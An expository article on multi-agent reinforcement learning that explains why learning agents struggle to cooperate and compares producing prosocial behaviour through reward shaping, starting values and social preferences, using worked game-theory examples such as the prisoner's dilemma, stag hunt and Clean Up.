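# Prosocial AI agents: telling architecture from reward design

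## What a learning agent is made of, and why cooperation is hard for it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. When several agents learn in the same environment, this is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Much of the research on it concerns prosocial behaviour, which is behaviour that benefits other agents, such as sharing food or leaving some of a harvest for later. Researchers have two broad ways of producing it. They can include other agents' welfare in the number an agent receives, or they can leave that number alone and build the agent differently, with other inputs, connections or memory. People disagree about which approach a given design uses.

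A small experiment shows how the disagreement arises. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) modelled two monkeys separated by a mesh, with food that only one could reach. At each step, the agent with the food (the Possessor) either eats, restoring its own energy, or passes the food to the other agent (the Partner), restoring the Partner's. A Possessor that regulated only its own energy rarely passed food, even when it could observe the Partner's energy. Sharing appeared when Yoshida and Man coupled the agents' internal states, so that the Partner's hunger counted, at half weight, as the Possessor's own.

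A designer can fairly say that this agent shares because of how it is wired, but a critic can reply that the wiring works by rewarding sharing. Reward in this model is proportional to the drop in the agent's hunger from one step to the next, so once the Partner's hunger counts towards the Possessor's, feeding the Partner earns the Possessor reward. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, the designers, Yoshida and Man (2024), themselves call the coupling a "term in the individual's reward function".

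### The parts of an agent

At each time step the agent receives an observation, such as an image of the part of the map around it. It chooses an action using its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given the observation. In current work a neural network computes these probabilities, and the network's adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the policy.

After acting, the agent receives a reward, a single number assigned by a rule called the reward function. In most of the games below, this rule is simple (eating an apple gives +1) and assigns rewards to events in the simulated world without labeling them as cooperation or defection.

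Training tries to raise the return, the discounted sum of rewards from some step onward:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily future rewards count. A reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its value at γ = 0.99, but less than 2% at 0.96. Cooperation often means giving up reward now for more later, so the choice of γ can strongly affect whether an agent learns to cooperate.

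The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given situation if it goes on following its current policy. Agents rarely know it exactly, so many of them include a critic, a network (or part of one) that learns to estimate it. The critic gives the learner something to compare against. If an action led to a better return than the critic expected, the difference, or advantage, is positive. A policy gradient method then changes the weights so that this action becomes more probable, and it does the reverse when the advantage is negative. In symbols, the update follows the average of

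∇ log π(a | o) × advantage,

where π(a | o) is the probability of action a given observation o, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the quantity fastest. Subtracting the critic's estimate reduces noise without changing the average direction. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, note that the same holds for anything one adds to or subtracts from the advantage that does not depend on the action. On average, a bonus unrelated to what the agent did teaches it nothing.

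The last component is the loss, a number that training lowers by adjusting the weights directly. The critic's loss is typically the squared error of its predictions. The policy's part can also be written as a loss, by negating the quantity to be raised. A reward acts less directly, because it depends on what happens in the environment and influences the weights only through the returns that follow an action. Designers can also add an auxiliary loss, which training minimises alongside the main one.

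Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, describe an agent with all of these pieces. Images pass through a convolutional network, the standard kind for pictures, and then through two more layers into an LSTM, a component that carries memory from step to step. Information about the other players' contributions enters just before the LSTM. The network outputs the policy and the critic's value estimate. The agent also uses that social information to compute an intrinsic reward, an extra reward term generated internally. Researchers usually interpret such terms as mechanisms inside the agent, but Hughes, Zhu and colleagues point out that they are mathematically equivalent to shaping, which means adding bonuses to the reward. Specialists therefore already know that the same mathematics can be described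 in two ways.

### Four things a designer can change

An agent's architecture is its components and how they are connected, which covers what the agent observes, what it remembers, and which modules feed into which. The learning rule, such as policy gradient, is the procedure that changes the agent's weights in response to experience. The objective is what the learning rule is meant to increase or decrease, including the reward function and any auxiliary losses. The training partners are the other agents in the environment during training.

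In the food-sharing experiment, letting the Possessor see the Partner's energy changes the architecture because it adds an input. The critic would say that coupling the two agents' hunger changes the objective, while the designer would say it changes the architecture. One could also leave the Possessor unchanged and give it a Partner that can share food in return.

Deep learning and neuroscience both use a similar division. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed that researchers describe brains, like artificial networks, by their architectures, learning rules and objective functions. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022) treats architecture, dataset and learning rule as separate choices when building network models of the brain. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a more recent paper on altered states of consciousness,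 lists objective function, architecture, learning rule and training data.

When agents learn together, each agent's training data depends on what the others do, because they are part of its environment. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that when one agent improves its policy, every other agent's data changes. Each agent therefore learns in an environment that changes as the others learn.

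### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of what makes cooperation hard for such agents already shows up in a game with two players and two actions. Each player cooperates or defects. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use these payoffs, with agent 1's payoff first:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
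| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 cooperate. Agent 1's expected payoff is the sum of its four payoffs, each multiplied by the chance of landing in that cell:

V₁ = −1·p₁p₂ − 3·p₁(1 − p₂) + 0·(1 − p₁)p₂ − 2·(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

When one multiplies this out, the terms in p₁p₂ cancel and leave

V₁ = −2 − p₁ + 2p₂.

The gradient of V₁ with respect to agent 1's probability of cooperating, p₁, is −1, whatever agent 2 does. Any learner that follows its own gradient will therefore cooperate less and less until it always defects. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) derives the update for the same game with side payments between the agents. When the payments are set to zero, the update contains the same −1.

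The other coefficient, +2, is what agent 1 gains from agent 2's cooperation. It never enters agent 1's update because agent 1 does not control p₂. Suppose both agents start at p = 0.5, where each expects −1.5, and each lowers its probability of cooperating by 0.1 per update. With the other agent's behaviour held fixed, each update gains an agent 0.1, but the other agent's update loses it 0.2. After five updates, both always defect and receive −2.

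A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. If the agents play once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Repeating the game changes this, because a policy can then depend on what happened earlier. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, cooperating forever brings −1 every round, for a return of −1/(1 − γ). Defecting forever brings 0 once and −2 in every later round, for a return of −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more. (Defecting once and then cooperating again gives the same threshold, because it replaces payoffs of −1 and −1 with 0 and −3.) So two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if they are patient enough. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium, and the folk theorem implies infinitely many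 others.

Learners may fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists. Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the repeated game with γ = 0.96, far above the threshold, and let each policy depend on the previous round. Over 50 runs, plain gradient learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. A partner whose policy starts out random does not yet consistently reward cooperation or punish defection, so the immediate loss from cooperating dominates the gradient, and both agents learn to defect before either can learn to reciprocate. Equilibrium selection means determining which of several stable outcomes the learners reach, without changing which outcomes are stable.

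Foerster and colleagues then changed only the learning rule. Their method, LOLA, adds a term to each agent's update for the effect of its own policy on the other agent's next update. With the same payoffs, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06. In a separate comparison, changing only a plain learner's partner from a copy of itself to a LOLA agent raised its average from −1.99 to −1.54. The LOLA agent did better in that pairing, averaging −1.28.

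### Three games with space and time

In richer environments, where an agent moves around, cooperation is a long course of behaviour that the agent has to learn rather than a single action. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives a definition that covers such cases. Given a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting ones, a game is a sequential social dilemma if it meets two conditions. First, universal cooperation must yield more reward than universal defection and more than being exploited by defectors. Second, there must be at least one of two temptations to defect: fear, where defecting yields more than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed, where defecting yields more even when many others cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma has both temptations.

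Three games of this kind recur in the research.

- **Clean Up**, from the same 2018 paper, has an orchard and a river. Eating an apple pays 1, but apples stop growing when the river fills with waste, and cleaning the river pays the cleaner nothing. Each episode starts with the river too dirty for any apples to grow.
- **Commons Harvest** comes from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. Cooperation here means leaving apples uneaten.
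- **Escape Room**, from Yang and colleagues, pays 10 to an agent that leaves through a door, but the door opens only while enough other agents pull a lever, and going to the lever costs 1. With two agents the best possible total is 9, and one of them has to end up with −1.

Commons Harvest shows most clearly that the difficulty comes from the presence of other agents. Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent learns to harvest apples sustainably. In a group, the same kind of agent became so efficient at gathering apples that the stock collapsed. At the low point, agents collected less than half as much as they had at the start of training, when they were moving at random.

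In their 2018 paper, Hughes and colleagues name two obstacles to cooperation. The first is collective action, the difficulty already visible in the prisoner's dilemma, and the second is temporal credit assignment, or working out which earlier action caused a later reward. An agent that cleans the river loses apples immediately, while the benefit appears later, at the far end of the map, and goes to everybody. Hughes and colleagues report that giving every agent the group's total reward also works poorly, because "lazy" agents collect their share while others do the work.

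Better training algorithms have not removed the problem. Mohamed and colleagues ran all three games in 2026 with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. Agents rewarded only for their own gains never learned to pull the lever and rarely cleaned the river. In Commons Harvest, when no agent could see another's rewards, these agents collected about half as much as the best agents trained with a social preference. A social preference is a term in the objective that depends on how other agents are doing.

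### Outcome and motive

Whether an agent helps others and why it does so are separate questions. Biologists define altruism by its effects alone. An organism behaves altruistically if it lowers its own expected number of offspring and raises that of others, and some of the best examples are insects that presumably have no conscious thoughts (*Biological Altruism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The encyclopedia's general entry on altruism instead covers behaviour that someone undertakes deliberately for another's sake. In psychology, *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) classifies motives by their ultimate goal, so someone who helps because helping ultimately benefits them has an egoistic motive, even if the help is just as useful.

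For artificial agents, a prosocial outcome is behaviour that benefits others, and a prosocial motive is an objective that depends on others' welfare. "Motive" here implies nothing about feelings.

Prosocial outcomes and prosocial objectives can occur independently. Two LOLA agents playing tit-for-tat produce a prosocial outcome although each agent's reward counts only its own payoff. The group in Commons Harvest eventually recovered from its collapse without any change in the agents' objectives. The agents learned to hit one another with a beam that removes the target from the game for 25 steps, which left fewer agents eating the apples and allowed the stock to survive. Conversely, Mohamed and colleagues gave agents in Clean Up a prosocial objective by strongly penalizing them for being ahead of the others. The agents stopped eating, and the group harvested nothing.

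The Possessor that passes food is harder to classify. Its objective depends on the Partner's hunger, which meets the definition of a prosocial motive. But it earns reward when its own drive falls, and a psychologist in Batson and Shaw's tradition could reasonably call that helping in order to feel better.

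## When a reward bonus and a starting value are the same thing

We can describe the Possessor as built to share or as rewarded for sharing, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would favour one description over the other. In a simpler case, a designer wants an agent to seek out certain situations. The designer can either give the agent a bonus for reaching them, or leave the rewards alone and start the agent with higher estimates of those situations' value. For one family of bonuses, there is a proof that the two agents learn in exactly the same way.

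### Bonuses that cancel out

Shaping, or adding bonuses to the reward, can lead an agent to learn badly wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If a step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, an agent can collect more reward by stepping back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

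The slides present a paper of the same name in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses are safe. Their solution attaches a score Φ, called the potential, to every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the discounted change in potential on top of its ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each position in Klassen's row, a step back now subtracts an extra 3 from the reward. Rocking back and forth therefore loses 2, just as it did without any bonus.

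The general argument is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. What remains depends only on the starting state, s₀. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

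Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any bonus that does not have this form, one can construct an environment in which it makes a worse policy optimal. Many such bonuses do no harm in a particular environment, but a designer who knows little about the environment can rely only on potentials.

If an episode ends at state s_N, the bonuses sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) after cancellation. They can then change which behavior is best, because the agent's actions affect which state comes last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped agent prefers the state with no reward for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends prevents this.

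### Raising the starting values

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the estimate from the latest step and the previous value in the table. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference to correct. The table needs starting values before learning begins, and these are usually zeros.

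Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One receives the bonus F, while the other receives no bonus but has all its entries for each state s start Φ(s) higher. Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experiences, they make the same corrections at every step.

The proof is by induction. If the corrections have matched so far, the second learner's entries still exceed the first's by exactly Φ. When the second learner computes its error, its best entry in the next state is higher than the first learner's by Φ(s′), which adds γΦ(s′) to the error. The entry it subtracts is higher by Φ(s), which adds −Φ(s). These two terms sum to F, the bonus that the first learner receives as reward. The two errors are therefore equal, and so are the next corrections.

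A simplified, one-agent version of Clean Up shows this. The river is either dirty or clean, and the agent can scrub or eat. Scrubbing a dirty river gives a reward of 0 and makes it clean, while eating beside a clean river gives a reward of 1 and leaves it dirty. Let γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, Φ(clean) = 2 and Φ(dirty) = 0. The bonus learner's table starts at zero, while the head-start learner's entries for the clean river start at 2.

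| Step | Bonus learner's error | Head-start learner's error | Corrected entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty river, agent scrubs | 0 + 1.8 + 0.9·0 − 0 = 1.8 | 0 + 0.9·2 − 0 = 1.8 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Clean river, agent eats | 1 − 2 + 0.9·0.9 − 0 = −0.19 | 1 + 0.9·0.9 − 2 = −0.19 | −0.095 and 1.905 |
| Dirty river, agent scrubs | 0 + 1.8 + 0.9·0 − 0.9 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9·2 − 0.9 = 0.9 | 1.35 and 1.35 |

The two tables still differ by 2 in the clean state and are equal in the dirty one. Since the surplus is the same for both actions in a state, it does not change which action has the higher value, or by how much. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' values. Examples are always taking the highest-valued action, doing so except for an occasional random choice (the ε-greedy rule), and giving higher-valued actions higher probability (the softmax rule). The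 two learners choose each action with the same probability under any of these rules.

The starting values are therefore reward-equivalent in a strong sense, because the whole course of learning is the same, not only the final behaviour. Someone watching the agent could not tell which method the designer had used. But neither method gives the agent a lasting reason to keep the river clean, because the ordinary rewards alone still determine the optimal policy.

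### Where the match breaks down

Wiewiora's proof covers learners that store a separate value for each state and action, and it extends to several algorithms related to Q-learning. It also requires that the choice of action depend only on the differences between Q-values. An agent that chose actions in proportion to their Q-values, for instance, would treat 1.905 and 2 quite differently from −0.095 and 0, even though both pairs differ by 0.095.

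*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict" and restates the result for a fixed sequence of samples. For learners that store their estimates in a table, the fixed sequence is less restrictive than it sounds, because two learners that act with the same probabilities also encounter the same samples with the same probabilities. The requirement of a table is harder to meet, because a neural network's starting estimates come from random weights, and a designer can't raise the estimate for one state without changing others.

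Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shaping and starting values interact even in simple tasks. They gave a Q-learner in a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true optimal value of each state. It learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they all started at 1 or all at −1. If the starting values are too high, the agent has to try every action before it can recognise a good one. If they are too low, whatever it tries first looks good. Müller and Kudenko correct for a bad start by adding a constant to the potential, which shifts every non-final reward equally. They also tested this on neural networks. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, only two of the constants they tried produced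 agents that reliably got out.

The equivalence also fails if the potential changes during training. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changing potentials still preserve optimal policies but can alter how the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko note that no choice of starting values reproduces the effect of a changing potential.

### Several learners, several stable outcomes

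*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends both results to groups of agents. Wiewiora's proof still holds with almost no changes, apart from a longer record of each experience. If every other agent's policy is fixed, shaping changes the return of each policy open to the remaining agent by the same −Φ(s₀), so its best responses don't change. The set of Nash equilibria is therefore the same with or without shaping.

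Shaping can still change which equilibrium the group reaches. A single tabular Q-learner eventually finds the optimum, and a poor potential only delays it. In a group, where agents learn from one another's behaviour, early differences can become permanent. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two Q-learners in a small coordination game. The first agent can choose a safe branch with a reward of 9. If it chooses the other branch, the reward is 10 if the two agents' actions match and −10 if they don't.

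Without shaping, the pair ended up matching 72% of the time. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, and one that favoured mismatching lowered it to zero. With the second potential, the agents settled on the safe branch rather than learning to mismatch, because mismatching is not an equilibrium and no potential can make it one. When Devlin and Kudenko instead gave plain bonuses for entering states, with 30 for the mismatch, the agents did learn to mismatch.

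### A repeated stag hunt

The same thing can happen with cooperation. In a stag hunt, two agents each decide whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or to forage alone. These are the low-risk payoffs from Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*:

| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
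| **Agent 1 forages** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting brings an average reward of 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, and foraging always brings 1. Hunting is better only when p exceeds 3/4.

Now suppose the agents repeat the game with γ = 0.9, and the state is the pair of actions from the previous round. Let Φ = 10 after a joint hunt and 0 otherwise.

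The potential does not increase what an agent loses by abandoning a joint hunt. Suppose the partner always hunts and the last round was a joint hunt. If the agent keeps hunting, it receives 9 − 10 = −1 in shaping each round, for a discounted total of −10. If it forages once and then returns to hunting, it receives −10, then +9 (8.1 after discounting), then −1 in every later round (a discounted total of −8.1), which also adds up to −10. Joint foraging also remains an equilibrium, because an agent that hunts alone never reaches the favoured state.

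Early learning is different because shaping can reverse its direction. Suppose two Q-learners with empty tables have just foraged together, and each picks its next action at random. Without shaping, the first updates move the estimate for hunting towards 0 and the estimate for foraging towards 1, averaged over the partner's choice. Both agents shift towards foraging, which lowers p and makes hunting even less rewarding. With shaping, a joint hunt brings 2 + 9 = 11, so the average for hunting is (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, against 1 for foraging. Both agents shift towards hunting, which makes hunting a better choice for the other, although an unlucky run of lone hunts could still send them back to foraging. By the equivalence, the designer could have produced the same initial shift by starting both entries for the joint-hunt state at 10.

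Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, did this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. They took their potential from Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players did the same thing in the previous round and otherwise defects. Two Pavlov players are in equilibrium when γ = 0.9. They entered Pavlov's state values into a Q-learner's table as starting values and paired it with an ordinary Q-learner. Over 1,000 runs, the starting values mainly helped in runs that would otherwise have scored poorly. The 25th percentile score rose from 1.51 for an ordinary learner to 2.25, while the median barely changed, from 2.78 to 2.79.

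Starting values can also lead a pair out of established defection. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) studied two players that share one Q-table and begin by always defecting. As they defect, their estimate for defecting falls towards the value of both defecting forever. If the estimate for cooperating started above that value, the estimate for defecting eventually drops below it, and the players try cooperating. Bertrand and colleagues proved that the pair then learns Pavlov if the starting values meet two further conditions. In simulation, the pair did not learn Pavlov when any one of these conditions was broken. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) also reports less cooperation from pessimistic starting values than from optimistic ones in every setting it covers.

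### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

All these successes came in games that already had a cooperative equilibrium. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has none, and shaping cannot add one. Both agents act once from s₀, and the episode ends. With the final potential at zero, the shaping reward is γ·0 − Φ(s₀) whatever the agents do. This changes each agent's reward by the same amount in all four outcomes, so defecting still gives each agent 1 more reward than cooperating.

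If a designer leaves enough potential on the outcome "both cooperated" to pay each agent 2, mutual cooperation brings each agent −1 + 2 = 1, while defecting against a cooperator still brings 0. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, as mutual defection still is, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. The agents keep this bonus because no later step takes it back, and the theorem does not cover it.

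If each agent receives the sum of both agents' rewards, mutual cooperation gives each −2, mutual defection −4, and either mixed outcome −3, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses this example to distinguish summing the rewards, which produces "a different game with a different answer", from using potentials that depend only on the state, which keeps the equilibria.

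### Gifts between selfish agents

Wang and colleagues found a way to influence which equilibrium learners reach without a designer choosing a potential. They let each agent attach a gift to its action, which subtracts 10 from its own reward and adds 10 to its partner's. Each agent still learns only from its own reward after gifts.

In a game played once, giving is always a mistake, because the giver would do better to take the same action and keep the 10. So no agent gives anything in a pure equilibrium (one without randomised choices), and Wang and colleagues proved that these equilibria match those of the original game one for one. The result holds for every one-shot game, so gifts cannot produce a pure cooperative equilibrium in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma either.

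Gifts did change where learning ended up. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of neural-network Q-learners 1,024 times in each game and counted how often they finished by hunting together:

| Stag hunt | Without gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (hunting alone costs 10) | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Medium risk (costs 6) | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Low risk (costs 2) | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Medium risk, ten rounds | 0.0% | 19.7% |

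Most pairs still ended up foraging, and when risk was low, gifts did slightly more harm than good, perhaps because extra actions make exploration harder. The ten-round result is also harder to interpret because an agent in a repeated game can make its behaviour depend on whether it has received a gift. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may create new equilibria.

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit of gifting as reduced risk, since a lone hunter that receives a gift loses less. That cannot be the whole explanation in the one-shot games. The partner chooses its gift without seeing what the recipient does, so on average a gift raises the payoffs of foraging and hunting equally. Received gifts therefore cancel out of the agents' average updates, yet gifting still helped when they computed those updates exactly. In that case, the benefit must come from how the agents unlearn their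 own giving.

### Selecting an equilibrium or changing the game

Suppose a designer adds a module to agents in a game with no cooperative equilibrium, and the agents settle into stable cooperation. If the game and the agents' objectives were unchanged, and each agent were making its best response to the others, cooperation would be an equilibrium by definition. So the game or the objectives must have changed, or at least one agent is not making its best response.

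The module may have changed the game, for example by letting agents meet again and remember the last round. It may have changed an agent's objective, as summing the rewards does. Or it may keep agents from best-responding. Bertrand and colleagues describe an example from earlier theoretical work on Q-learners without memory. For some payoffs and rates of exploration, such learners can settle into partial cooperation, with equal value estimates for cooperating and defecting, although defecting would give a higher reward against any fixed opponent.

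In a game that already has a cooperative equilibrium, we can infer little about an agent's objective from its cooperation alone. Babes and colleagues also paired their learner with a partner that cooperates unconditionally. The learner had the same starting values that had helped it cooperate with another learner, but it still learned to exploit this partner, defecting almost every round and averaging 3.97 out of a possible 4.

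## The same social preference placed in the reward and in the learning rule

To stop a learner from permanently exploiting an unconditional cooperator, a designer has to make the learner give weight to the partner's loss. Designers usually do this by adding a social preference to the reward. In October 2026, Mohamed and colleagues tested this method and, separately, put the same preferences into the learning rule while leaving the reward unchanged. Their experiment is close to a controlled test of whether the placement of a social preference matters.

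### Adding the partner's reward

The simplest social preference is a weighted sum. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give agent 1 the utility

U₁ = (1 − s)R₁ + sR₂,

where R₁ and R₂ are the two agents' rewards and s is the share of the weight that goes to the partner. Dividing by 1 − s doesn't change which action is best, so only the partner's weight relative to the agent's own matters. Call it w = s/(1 − s).

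In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1's expected payoff was −2 − p₁ + 2p₂, and by symmetry agent 2's is −2 − p₂ + 2p₁. If agent 1 learns from its own payoff plus w times its partner's, the gradient with respect to p₁ is

−1 + 2w.

The 2 is agent 2's gain from agent 1's cooperation. When w exceeds one half (s above one third), the gradient is positive whatever agent 2 does, so cooperation becomes the dominant action. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium, a change that no potential could have produced.

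In a stag hunt, the same preference affects only which equilibrium the agents reach. With the low-risk payoffs from the previous section, an agent without the preference should hunt if the probability that its partner hunts is above 3/4. The preference lowers this threshold to 3(1 − s)/4, or 3/8 at equal weights. Foraging together remains an equilibrium for any s below 1, but learners reach joint hunting from more starting points. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved a general version of this result, which holds even if only one of the two agents is prosocial. In their two-player simulations, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. With five players, one prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could help a great deal, but when everyone played with everyone, even several prosocial agents sometimes made no difference.

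In their abstract, they ask how to "change the learning rule of a single agent", but they change only its reward and keep the same policy gradient algorithm.

A weighted sum doesn't measure how rewards are divided among agents. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in Clean Up on their own reward plus a multiple of everyone else's. The groups earned more in total, but in every solution with a total above 20, at least one agent earned nothing.

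### Inequity aversion

A designer can instead penalise inequality. In their 2018 paper, Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula from behavioural economics, in which agent i receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − a/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − b/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0).

N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents. eⱼ is a running total of agent j's recent rewards, which fades a little at each step. The formula uses this total because agents eat at different moments, so the rewards from a single step are a poor measure of who is doing well. The first sum penalises an agent for having less than others, and the second for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt.

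The prisoner's dilemma shows how this differs from benevolence. An agent that defects against a cooperator ends up 3 ahead, so it gets 0 − 3b, compared with −1 for cooperating. If b is above one third, cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. Against a defector, though, the agent gets −3 − 3a for cooperating and −2 for defecting, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Strong enough guilt therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and envy makes lone cooperation even worse.

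In Clean Up, the guilt term helped. Groups of five guilty agents found solutions in which two consistently cleaned, but most of the group had to be guilty, because agents without guilt could exploit those with it. In the harvesting game, a single envious agent out of five was enough. It fined agents that took too many apples, using a beam that takes 1 reward from the agent firing it and 50 from the agent it hits, and the group lost a lot of reward to these fines. It is also odd to call envy prosocial, since in a separate test envious agents pressed a button that removed another agent's uneaten apples, although they gained none themselves.

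Part of the benefit comes from timing. An agent that eats while others clean receives a negative reward from guilt almost at once, which makes temporal credit assignment easier. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the improvement disappeared. The paper's supplement calls the approach both an inductive bias and an intrinsic reward. Both descriptions are accurate, since a reward term can make a behaviour easier to learn.

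Comparing rewards also assumes that equal rewards mean equal behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prisoner whose earlier conviction adds five years to every sentence. In the running prisoner's dilemma, this subtracts 5 from each of agent 2's payoffs. The subtraction doesn't change the incentives of a selfish learner or of one that maximises a weighted sum of rewards. But an envious agent 2 is now behind by 5 when both cooperate and by 2 when it defects against a cooperator, so envy adds 3a to its gain from defecting. Demir and colleagues instead measure each agent's success within its own range of rewards. In their unequal versions of the games, agents using this measure learned to cooperate faster.

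Designers mostly choose the weights by trial and error. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) tried to estimate a guilt weight from changes in people's reported happiness after a gamble went badly for a partner. Agents with the resulting weight of 1.118 chose the safe option 46% of the time, compared with 48% for humans and 40% for agents with a weight of 1. This is weak evidence for the method, because the weight's standard error was 7.39 and Mehta and Shah trained each version only once.

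### Rewarding influence, with no term for welfare

The preferences so far depend on other agents' rewards. The main proposal of Jaques and colleagues was to reward an agent for affecting what others do. At each step the agent asks how another agent's next action would have changed if it had acted differently. Agent k's influence reward is

cₖ = Σ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ],

summed over the other agents j. The first distribution gives j's probable actions after what k actually did, and the second averages over everything k might have done. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. Suppose k has two equally likely actions, and j turns left with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. Either action then earns k about 0.37, whether turning left is good for j or not.

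*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the influence reward applies "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". In one test, an agent could release another from a box or eat apples. An ordinary learner never opened the box, while an influence-seeking one did so in 88% of runs, because freeing the other agent greatly changes its behaviour. The formula would also reward trapping a free agent if that changed its behaviour enough. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative. *PIMAEX* (2025) makes the reward depend on welfare by multiplying influence by the influenced agent's reward.

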